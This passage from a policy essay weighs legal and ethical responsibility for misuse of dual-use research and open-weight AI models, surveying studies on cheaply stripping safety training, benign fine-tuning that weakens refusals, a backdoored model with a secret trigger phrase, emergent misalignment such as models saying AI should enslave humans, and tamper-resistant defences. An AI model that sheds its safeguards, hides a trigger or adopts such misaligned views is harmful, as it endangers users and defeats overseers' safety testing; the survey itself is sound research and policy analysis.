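Criminal law works best here when it controls physical things. An inspector can count vials in a freezer, and a laboratory's staff know whether it has registered. It is much harder to tell when a sentence in a manuscript becomes a controlled export, or whether a conference talk needs a licence. The select-agent rules also barely cover ideas, and researchers can publish a dangerous finding about a listed pathogen without sending anyone the pathogen.

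Victims have occasionally sued. After the 2001 anthrax letters killed Robert Stevens, a Florida photo editor, his widow argued that the US government had failed to secure the anthrax in its laboratories. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such materials owes the public reasonable care to keep them out of the wrong hands, even when a third party's crime directly causes the harm. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011. The duty in that case covered dangerous material but not published knowledge. The oversight system relies almost entirely on advance review to address the risk that a stranger might misuse such knowledge.

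### What researchers owe for other people's misuse

The moral objection to this is that only the attacker is responsible for an attack. A scientist who publishes an honest study of influenza has hurt no one, and the person who turns it into a weapon has freely chosen to do harm.

In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-Use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007), the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid treat the choice of whether to do dual-use research as an ethical dilemma for the researcher. The same study may help doctors save lives and help a malicious person kill. A researcher who can foresee the misuse is choosing whether to provide the means for it, and good intentions don't settle whether that is acceptable. But if the work would have led to a vaccine, refusing to do it could also harm people. Miller and Selgelid conclude that some research may be impermissible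 and that limits on sharing results can sometimes be justified. They consider several arrangements for deciding which cases these are, from complete freedom for the individual scientist, through an independent authority, to full government control.

In *Taking Due Care* (2008), Frida Kuhlau and colleagues argue that scientists should help prevent a harm if preventing it is within their professional responsibility and ability, they could reasonably foresee it, it outweighs the benefits of the work, and nobody could cause it more easily by other means. By these criteria, scientists have no general duty to prevent bioterrorism, because that is beyond their power. They do have duties to consider how others might misuse their research, protect sensitive materials and knowledge, and report suspicious activity.

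These conditions help clarify the disagreement over H5N1. Fouchier could foresee that people would worry about misuse, since he called the result "very bad news" when he announced it. He argued that publication would do more good than harm and that terrorists had easier methods. Both points depend on facts about disease surveillance and terrorist capabilities that a virologist may not know.

Van der Bruggen says that scientists should be socially aware but cannot be expected to master the security questions as well, which is a good reason to have a mixed group judge dual-use research. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences advised the Dutch government to create a permanent independent commission that researchers could consult at any stage of a project. The government declined in October 2014 because it thought its own export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

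The ethical argument supports a duty to consider, consult and take precautions. It gives much less support to holding a scientist responsible for every later misuse, because someone who has met those duties has done what could reasonably be expected. Similarly, the American rules penalise investigators who hide a risk but require nothing further of those who report it and follow the approved plan.

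### Where the system fails

The most obvious gap is in the oversight of privately funded research. According to the July policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation. For now, an institution that takes any federal life-science money must also assess its privately funded projects and report the dangerous ones each year. A company with no federal funding is only strongly encouraged to do the same and warned that not doing so may affect future grants.

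An American drug company paid researchers at the University of Alberta to synthesise horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, and a journal published the work in 2018. The American rules did not apply, because there was no federal grant to withhold and horsepox was not on the list of 15 agents. Canada has a stronger law, which requires licences for work with many pathogens whoever funds it. Even a binding law like this needs officials who understand what they are approving. The researchers had consulted the regulators, but a WHO committee later observed that the authorities might not have fully appreciated what was at stake.

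The system also depends heavily on self-assessment. The researcher who wants to do a project is the first to decide whether it is dangerous, and can lose the grant by honestly answering yes. Expertise does not remove the problem. Fouchier had served on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code of conduct, and he believed his experiments were compatible with it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar weakness in the 2017 review. Its *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023) criticised HHS for not explaining when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", so funders had to interpret the phrase themselves when deciding what to refer.

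The 2026 policy's random audits should help, but at least three-quarters of negative answers will go unaudited each year, so much still depends on how carefully the funding agencies read applications. The definitions also remain vague. According to Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), a Chinese news report, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage all infectious-disease research.

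There is some evidence for the second worry. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease, and all 40 remain on hold. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk banning useful work. A researcher who could lose five years of funding for failing to recognise a danger has good reason to avoid whole areas of study.

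National rules also vary widely. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export, while the United States had no law to stop him from posting his findings online. A scientist who cannot get approval or funding in one country may get both in another. To limit this, the American policy bars American funding for research in countries of concern and requires foreign partners elsewhere to meet American standards. It cannot govern foreign research that needs no American money, and once one country allows publication, people everywhere can read the results.

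### The boiler case under prior review

If a regulator applied these rules to AI models, whether or not they suit them, the lab would be the investigator. Before publishing the weights, it would have to state in writing whether the model could contribute to serious harm, including after fine-tuning. For an ordinary chat model with knowledge of boilers, the lab could truthfully answer no, because the biological rules are meant for disasters such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals, and one poisoned visitor falls far below that threshold. The lab could therefore publish without further review and would have breached no duty in either version of the case.

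The lab's responsibility would be different if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The lab would have to test what the model might do after fine-tuning, show the results to an independent body and accept its decision. It would be at fault if it concealed a bad result, even if nobody ever misused the model. If it reported everything and followed the conditions of approval, it would have met its duty, regardless of any later attack.

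The hobbyist would also have duties, because a biologist who builds on published work has to assess the new project separately. In the deliberate version, he would have to declare that he was removing the model's refusals. In the accidental version, he would have to stop and report the dangerous advice if he noticed it, though he might never notice it without testing. But he has no grant to lose and no institution to review his plans. Like a privately funded biologist, he could ignore the procedure unless the legislature made it binding on everyone.

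Neither version of this system has a way to compensate anyone, so the visitor would still have to sue.

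## How cheaply safety training is removed, and how it is lost by accident

The visitor's claims against the lab and the hobbyist depend largely on what each could have foreseen. If every developer knows that somebody will remove the safety training from a published model, the lab can hardly claim that it didn't foresee what the hobbyist did. The hobbyist may be innocent if harmless data can damage safety training without any visible sign. Researchers have tested both possibilities since 2023, and the evidence on deliberate removal is much stronger than the evidence on accidental loss.

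### The cost of deliberate removal

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) describes a $0.20 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent under $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model to about 1 per cent. The model kept its general abilities on two benchmarks.

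People have since removed the safeguards from much larger models. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that researchers had demonstrated targeted removal of safeguards on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, and that other large open-weight models had lost theirs within days of release. Hadley gives no price for the Kimi K2 work, so $200 may not be enough to do the same to today's largest models.

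In July 2026 he also wrote that nobody outside the labs knew whether the newest releases would resist the same treatment. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the model that turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, in August, and by the end of that month a start-up was selling a stripped version. According to Sun Media's *Amid AI Safety Concerns, Abliteration Offers a Model That Never Says No* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the start-up markets the model for offensive computer security work and says the stripped version kept the original's reasoning, programming and agent abilities.

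Removing safety training also takes less skill than it used to. It required a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free tool automated the job. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of public repositories, found that people published about 89 newly stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

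### How many stripped models people share

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 models whose safeguards the uploader had intentionally removed, and 8,164 compressed copies of them that other people had made to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models still circulate.

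Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000, and found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 per cent of the uncensored ones as breaking its content policy. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of safety training.

| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
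|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Uncensored models, 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Original stripped models, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies, same period | 8,164 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models tagged as stripped, July 2026 | More than 6,500 |

The totals differ partly because the counts use different definitions. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' count is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its original developer published, so "uncensored" doesn't always mean that somebody removed a safeguard. 10a Labs counted repository pages, though several pages can hold the same weights, and used an AI classifier without checking its accuracy against human judgement. These differences hardly matter for foreseeability, since every total is in the thousands.

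Most of this activity involves fairly small models. Those with three to eight billion parameters, which run on a good laptop, make up 41 per cent of the entries that 10a Labs found. The largest models need far more hardware, but Hadley calls this only a logistical barrier, because it disappears once a company removes such a model's safety training and rents out access.

### What stripped models do when asked

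Tech Against Terrorism's pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests for help with terrorism from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each test was a single request, with no second attempt after a refusal. Two of the models were versions with their safeguards removed that third parties had uploaded to public repositories. One complied with 89 per cent of the requests and the other with 100 per cent.

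Two models are a small sample, and Hadley does not report how often the unmodified originals complied. A 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found a lower figure, with uncensored models complying with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. Safety training is therefore often not fully removed, but the models still comply with most unsafe requests.

Unmodified models did not do especially well in the pilot either. Across all 27 models, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals. In another 15 per cent, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. Compliance with the same technical request rose from 17 per cent when the tester admitted a harmful purpose to 42 per cent when the tester claimed to be a researcher. Someone willing to lie could therefore get a good deal of help without removing a model's safety training. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi,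 ranked with Anthropic's closed Claude as the safest, which suggests that open-weight models can refuse well before anyone modifies them.

Refusal rates are also a poor measure of harm. A model stripped of its safety training may agree to everything but answer badly, and Hadley warns that removing the training can damage performance, especially in the largest models. Lermen and colleagues saw no such damage on their two benchmarks, but general tests may miss a loss of skill in one dangerous subject. About a third of the responses in the pilot gave a would-be attacker meaningful help beyond an ordinary web search, though this doesn't show whether such help leads to more attacks.

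A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that a model is safe. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to hide what they had done to it. It gave seriously harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of plain requests, close to the original model's 1.8 per cent, but to 63.3 per cent when the request included a secret phrase. A host that ran an automatic refusal test on popular downloads would catch models like the hobbyist's, which is advertised as unrestricted, but it could miss a model whose maker had tried to hide the change.

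### Ordinary data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues also trained models on three harmless datasets. Alpaca and Dolly are popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to discuss images. After one pass through the data, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the responses. The table shows the share of responses that received the worst possible score before and after training. The last row gives the results for deliberately harmful data.

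| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |

Ordinary data did less damage than harmful data, but a model that gives a seriously harmful answer to one dangerous request in six is much less safe than one that almost never does. Llama-2 also generally lost more of its safety training when the researchers adjusted the weights by larger amounts at each step. Mixing examples of safe refusals into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of seriously harmful answers from 31.8 per cent to about 20 per cent, so a careful modifier could have reduced the problem but not solved it.

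Later work has found the same weakness in other models. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites examples from several model families and from models adapted for biomedicine, finance and law. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it in models that process sound.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises researchers' explanations for why safety training is so easily lost. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of an answer and on a small share of the weights, so a slight change can undo it. It is also brief compared with the training before it, and further training may move the model back towards its earlier behaviour. The content of the new data also matters, including how closely it resembles the developer's safety training data.

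These experiments differ somewhat from the accidental version of the boiler case. Qi and colleagues measured how often models helped with plainly harmful requests, while the landlord asked in good faith about a boiler that kept shutting itself off. The same loss of caution might plausibly lead a model to suggest bypassing the cut-off instead of calling an engineer, but they did not test this.

### Emergent misalignment

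In February 2025 another group reported an accident in which models gave bad answers to innocent questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the version later published in Nature, describes how the group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with replies. Every reply in this training data contained code with a security flaw, and none mentioned it.

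The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new requests. In conversations unrelated to programming, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave harmful advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because narrow training produced broad misbehaviour that was absent from the training data.

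The study used three controls to find the cause. Models trained on similar requests with secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. This suggests that the flawed code alone was not enough and that it mattered whether the assistant appeared to be deceiving the user.

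The third control was a model trained to comply with harmful requests, like the hobbyist's in the deliberate version. It complied but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The insecure-code models typically refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless ones. A modifier who only compared refusals before and after training could therefore conclude that an insecure-code model was safe. To catch the problem, he would also have to ask ordinary questions and read the answers.

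The rate ranged from close to zero in weaker models to about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1, a newer closed model. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Betley and colleagues cite later experiments that produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and incorrect answers about car maintenance.

### How well the finding has held up

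The 20 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions partly because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment using 240 unfinished sentences as prompts. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters, training each twice from different random starting points. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. The effect was generally stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

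They also found that the misbehaviour appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new coding skill. Betley and colleagues are less optimistic, because their Qwen model kept getting better at the task after the misalignment began. The groups may disagree because they used different models and tests. A hobbyist would not know when to stop without testing for misalignment during training.

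A comparison published in November 2026 covered fewer models but a wider range of training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

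shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived users in 20 per cent of answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model misbehaves every time.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models shifted least, which is encouraging, but the training method changed only some parts of Qwen3.8-27B and may have had little effect on it. Ministral also lost general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the shift. They trained each combination only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a second run can turn out differently.

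The controls in this study are the closest evidence for the accidental boiler case. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same questions but with good answers instead of bad ones. These models hardly changed. A hobbyist who trains on accurate plumbing advice might expect to do little harm, although Qi and colleagues found substantial damage from ordinary data. The two groups used different models, training settings and tests, so neither result refutes the other.

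Small details of the training data can also change the outcome. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples. Much of that recovery depended on the length of the replies in the training data, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. They concluded that the effect is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied.

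### Why narrow training spreads

One explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. On this account, training it to write insecure code strengthens an internal pattern associated with a toxic character, which then influences its other answers. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers found such patterns inside models and reduced the misbehaviour by suppressing them. Another explanation is based on the intent implied by the data, which fits their finding that training on insecure code did not cause broad misbehaviour when the user had asked for such code. Other explanations concern the training process.

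Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data, so nobody has been able to test the explanations against one another. The theory that safety training is the sole cause does look wrong, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in a model that had never received any.

Without a settled explanation, a developer cannot reliably predict which datasets will damage a model's alignment. Reading the data may not reveal the problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature in April 2026, describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated lists of numbers. Researchers deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. A hobbyist who used another model to write his training data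 could therefore check every line and find nothing wrong.

### What the lab and the hobbyist could have foreseen

A lab that published its weights in 2026 could not credibly claim to be surprised when someone deliberately removed its safeguards. The cost of doing so had been public since 2023, and a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described numerous open-weight models that people had fine-tuned to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. The lab should expect somebody to do this to any popular model.

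The hobbyist cannot show that he meant no harm by pointing to harmless-looking training data. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that looked harmless, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised its rate of seriously harmful answers from zero to 87.3 per cent. Advertising the fine-tuned model as unrestricted is much better evidence of what he intended.

When safety training is lost by accident, whether the lab could have foreseen it depends on what went wrong. If ordinary data weakened the model's refusals, the lab had ample notice. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, January 2024) advised developers to tell customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. It gave the example of someone who customises a model for a school app without realising that the training has removed the model's safety measures. A lab that still gave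 no such warning in 2026 would have little excuse.

If the hobbyist's plumbing answers were wrong, the model may simply have learned what he taught it. Data copied from an internet forum could easily include advice to bypass a cut-off. Checking the answers was his job, and the lab could do little beyond giving a general warning. Emergent misalignment is a less likely explanation if only a few answers were bad, since in one experiment that Betley and colleagues cite, it appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure.

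The lab's position is strongest if the data was accurate and the model still gave dangerous advice to a landlord who asked in good faith. None of these experiments shows this happening with repair advice, and Domingues and colleagues' controls suggest it may be rare. The hobbyist could be innocent too, because nothing in his data would have alerted him. But he was publishing a repair adviser, and asking it a few questions about faulty boilers might have exposed the problem, whatever its cause.

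Developers could settle much of this by fine-tuning their own models before release, if they repeated each run several times and tested the results with everyday safety questions as well as dangerous requests. They could also publish what it costs to remove safety training from the full-size model and how much of its ability the model keeps. The wide range of scores in Domingues and colleagues' study suggests that a developer can learn how easily its own model goes wrong. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that testing a base model reveals little about the versions others make from it, which is true when the test covers only the unmodified weights.

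Someone also needs to measure how often fine-tuning weakens safety training by accident outside the laboratory. 10a Labs searched mainly for names and descriptions that mark a model as stripped, and Stokel-Walker's figure relies on tags. People who weaken a model by accident don't label it that way. A host could take a random sample of ordinary fine-tuned models and compare each with its original. Without such a survey, nobody can say whether the accidental boiler case would happen with one modified model in ten or one in ten thousand.

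## Whether safeguards can survive fine-tuning

A lab that could foresee the removal of its safeguards was careless only if it could reasonably have done something about it. Leaving out a sturdier safeguard looks negligent if one existed. Otherwise, the lab's choice was whether to publish the weights at all. Anyone who argues that the lab should have used better safeguards therefore needs evidence that some safeguard would have survived the third party's fine-tuning.

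Researchers have tried two main ways to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. One is to train a finished model so that later training has less effect on it. The other is to keep dangerous material out of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Researchers usually measure durability by how many steps of fine-tuning a safeguard withstands. In each step, an attacker shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights once.

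### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta and gave it an ordinary safeguard against answering questions related to weapons. They then trained it for 750 more rounds, and in each round simulated attackers fine-tuned the model for 64 steps to bring the dangerous knowledge back. The method measured how much of that knowledge the attacks recovered, then adjusted the weights from before the attack so that similar attacks would recover less.

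The training minimises a sum of two parts:

λ₁ × average of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L₁ is low when the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and the method averages it over several kinds of attack. L₂ is low when the unattacked model predicts ordinary text well and processes it internally much as it did before the resistance training. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1 for biosecurity.

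The definition of L₁ mattered a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's model as wrong as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success when they rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its guesses evenly over many possible next words. The model eventually resisted the simulated attacks through all 64 steps.

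The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
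| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On these averages, TAR did far better than earlier methods. With the best of those, the biosecurity score rose back to 61.3 per cent. But four of the 26 biosecurity attacks raised the TAR model's score to 60 per cent or more. An attacker can try many settings and keep whichever works, so the worst result matters more than the average.

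TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average. A lab that used it would give every user a noticeably worse model to hinder a few, and a court deciding whether the lab took reasonable care could take that into account.

The deliberate version of the boiler case depends on whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and TAR helped much less with that. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5 per cent for the same Llama model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

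### What independent testers found

Researchers who design a defence tend to report better results than outsiders can reproduce. According to Casper and colleagues, these researchers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while independent teams have found that the best methods withstand only several hundred training steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper, cautions against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

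*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model with added defences such as TAR. It tested nine kinds of tampering, two of which used only harmless data. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. Without that limit, the results could mislead, because tampering can also destroy a model's general ability. In one case, the score fell from 59 to 18 per cent, which may have left the model of little use to an attacker.

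Harm scores ran from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any tampering the TAR model got only about 18 per cent on the general ability test, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended version. It scored lower partly because it did not give its answers in the requested format.

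Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models. None of the defences reliably resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests. Under one attack, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93 for harm, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

Some defences did better against weaker attacks, so a safeguard that fails against sabotage may still prevent some accidents. In one set of tests, Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of the training data harmful. Booster, a defence they tuned for these conditions, cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A determined attacker would not accept such limits, but they resemble the situation of a careless hobbyist who copies data from a forum and misses a few bad answers. Another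 defence, CRL, reduced the average harm score after training on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, both from 2026, report tests that broke other defences in ways their designers had not planned for. The failures may also have theoretical reasons. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes fundamental limits that may rule out some kinds of defence, and points researchers towards cryptography and changes to how models are built.

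### Filtering the pretraining data

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted models that knew little about biological threats but were otherwise normal.

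Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents about potentially dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then checked the rest and removed only those it classified as dangerous, in order to keep harmless documents such as a news report that mentions two pathogens. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model.

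O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter did not use the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was about 8 per cent of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9 per cent in a shorter final part. The weak filter used the classifier in the final part and removed about 5 per cent of documents there.

The researchers attacked the filtered models by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text removed from their original training data. The models resisted substantially throughout, and withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after the original training. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid a leading defence of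 the kind added later.

The main weakness of filtering is that someone can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A further defence added after training made the models much less able to use the abstract, but nothing the team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The researchers observe that a model adds little if its user could find the same information by searching. That is less reassuring when the user is a novice who needs help understanding a technical paper.

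The study also used multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats, and its models had no training as chatbots. It shows that filtering can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, but not how much harder that gap would make it to build a weapon.

### Whether filtering works in larger models

The leading open-weight models have over a hundred times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*, so it matters a great deal how model size changes the effect of filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed individual words and phrases about medicine, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the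 computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30.

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their original training. Nobody knows which trend would matter more in a trillion-parameter model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning recovery takes at several model sizes, but in protein language models.

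Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made it harder for fine-tuning to restore knowledge that had been filtered out of a model's training data. While pretraining a model on filtered text, they periodically adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

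Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering had no useful effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that filtering seems to work better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic within it. They count hacking among the unsolved cases because the knowledge needed to attack a computer system is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it.

### Misleading the attacker

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on documents containing false biology. This barely slowed attackers and often increased the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect the documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

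*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports more success from training models to give fluent but wrong answers once someone has removed their refusals. Across the eight models tested, between 51 and 90 per cent of answers to dangerous requests contained a fatal flaw after an attack, at least 27 percentage points more than in undefended models. This could waste an attacker's time, but it is not reliable. On one model, a persistent attacker could still reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3 per cent of the requests, and the share was considerably higher on some other models. The tests also focused on attackers who had no trustworthy source to check the answers against.

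The idea suits weapons, where a recipe that fails is usually better than one that works. It would protect the visitor badly, because a wrong answer about a gas boiler could lead to someone being poisoned just as easily as correct instructions for sabotaging it.

### Why filtering suits knowledge better than attitudes

A recipe for a toxin consists of precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. If a developer removes those documents from the training data, the model has little from which to reconstruct the facts. But rudeness, dishonesty and a willingness to help with anything require no specialised knowledge, and examples occur throughout ordinary writing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why filtering out biology worked, while other teams' attempts to filter out toxic text did not make models reliably harder to corrupt. A model may even need to have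 seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

Refusal is an attitude in this sense, so the hobbyist can train it away without supplying any missing facts. But filtering can make refusal easier to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical words refused these questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and refused few others. The model whose developers had removed whole medical documents from its training data refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can easily learn to refuse when a question is full of unfamiliar words.

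To shape a model's attitudes, adding good examples to its training data may work better than removing bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models behaved better when researchers removed discussion of AI from the training text, but improved far more when they added artificial documents showing AI systems behaving well. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the data. If that result carries over to leading models, developers could start from a better-behaved model by adding relatively little text, though the good behaviour would still need to survive any further training by a modifier.

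Filtering documents about dangerous science out of a model's training data would prevent only some accidents. If a teacher fine-tuned a filtered model on history lessons and weakened its refusals, the model still couldn't tell a pupil how to make a biological weapon, because the lessons would not supply the missing science. But it could become dishonest or cruel, since those tendencies do not depend on the removed documents.

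Filtering also wouldn't help in the accidental version of the boiler case, because the hobbyist's training damaged the assistant's caution, which no filter on facts can protect.

### Whether raising the attacker's cost is worth it

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make removal burdensome. They doubt that current methods make it burdensome enough, since even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues similarly say of their own result that anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps could run several thousand more for very little money.

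Their longest attack used two high-end chips for about 17 hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. If the twentyfold gain in *DETER* also applied to these models, which nobody has shown, the attack would cost about $2,000. If computing costs then halved every year, it would cost $250 after three years.

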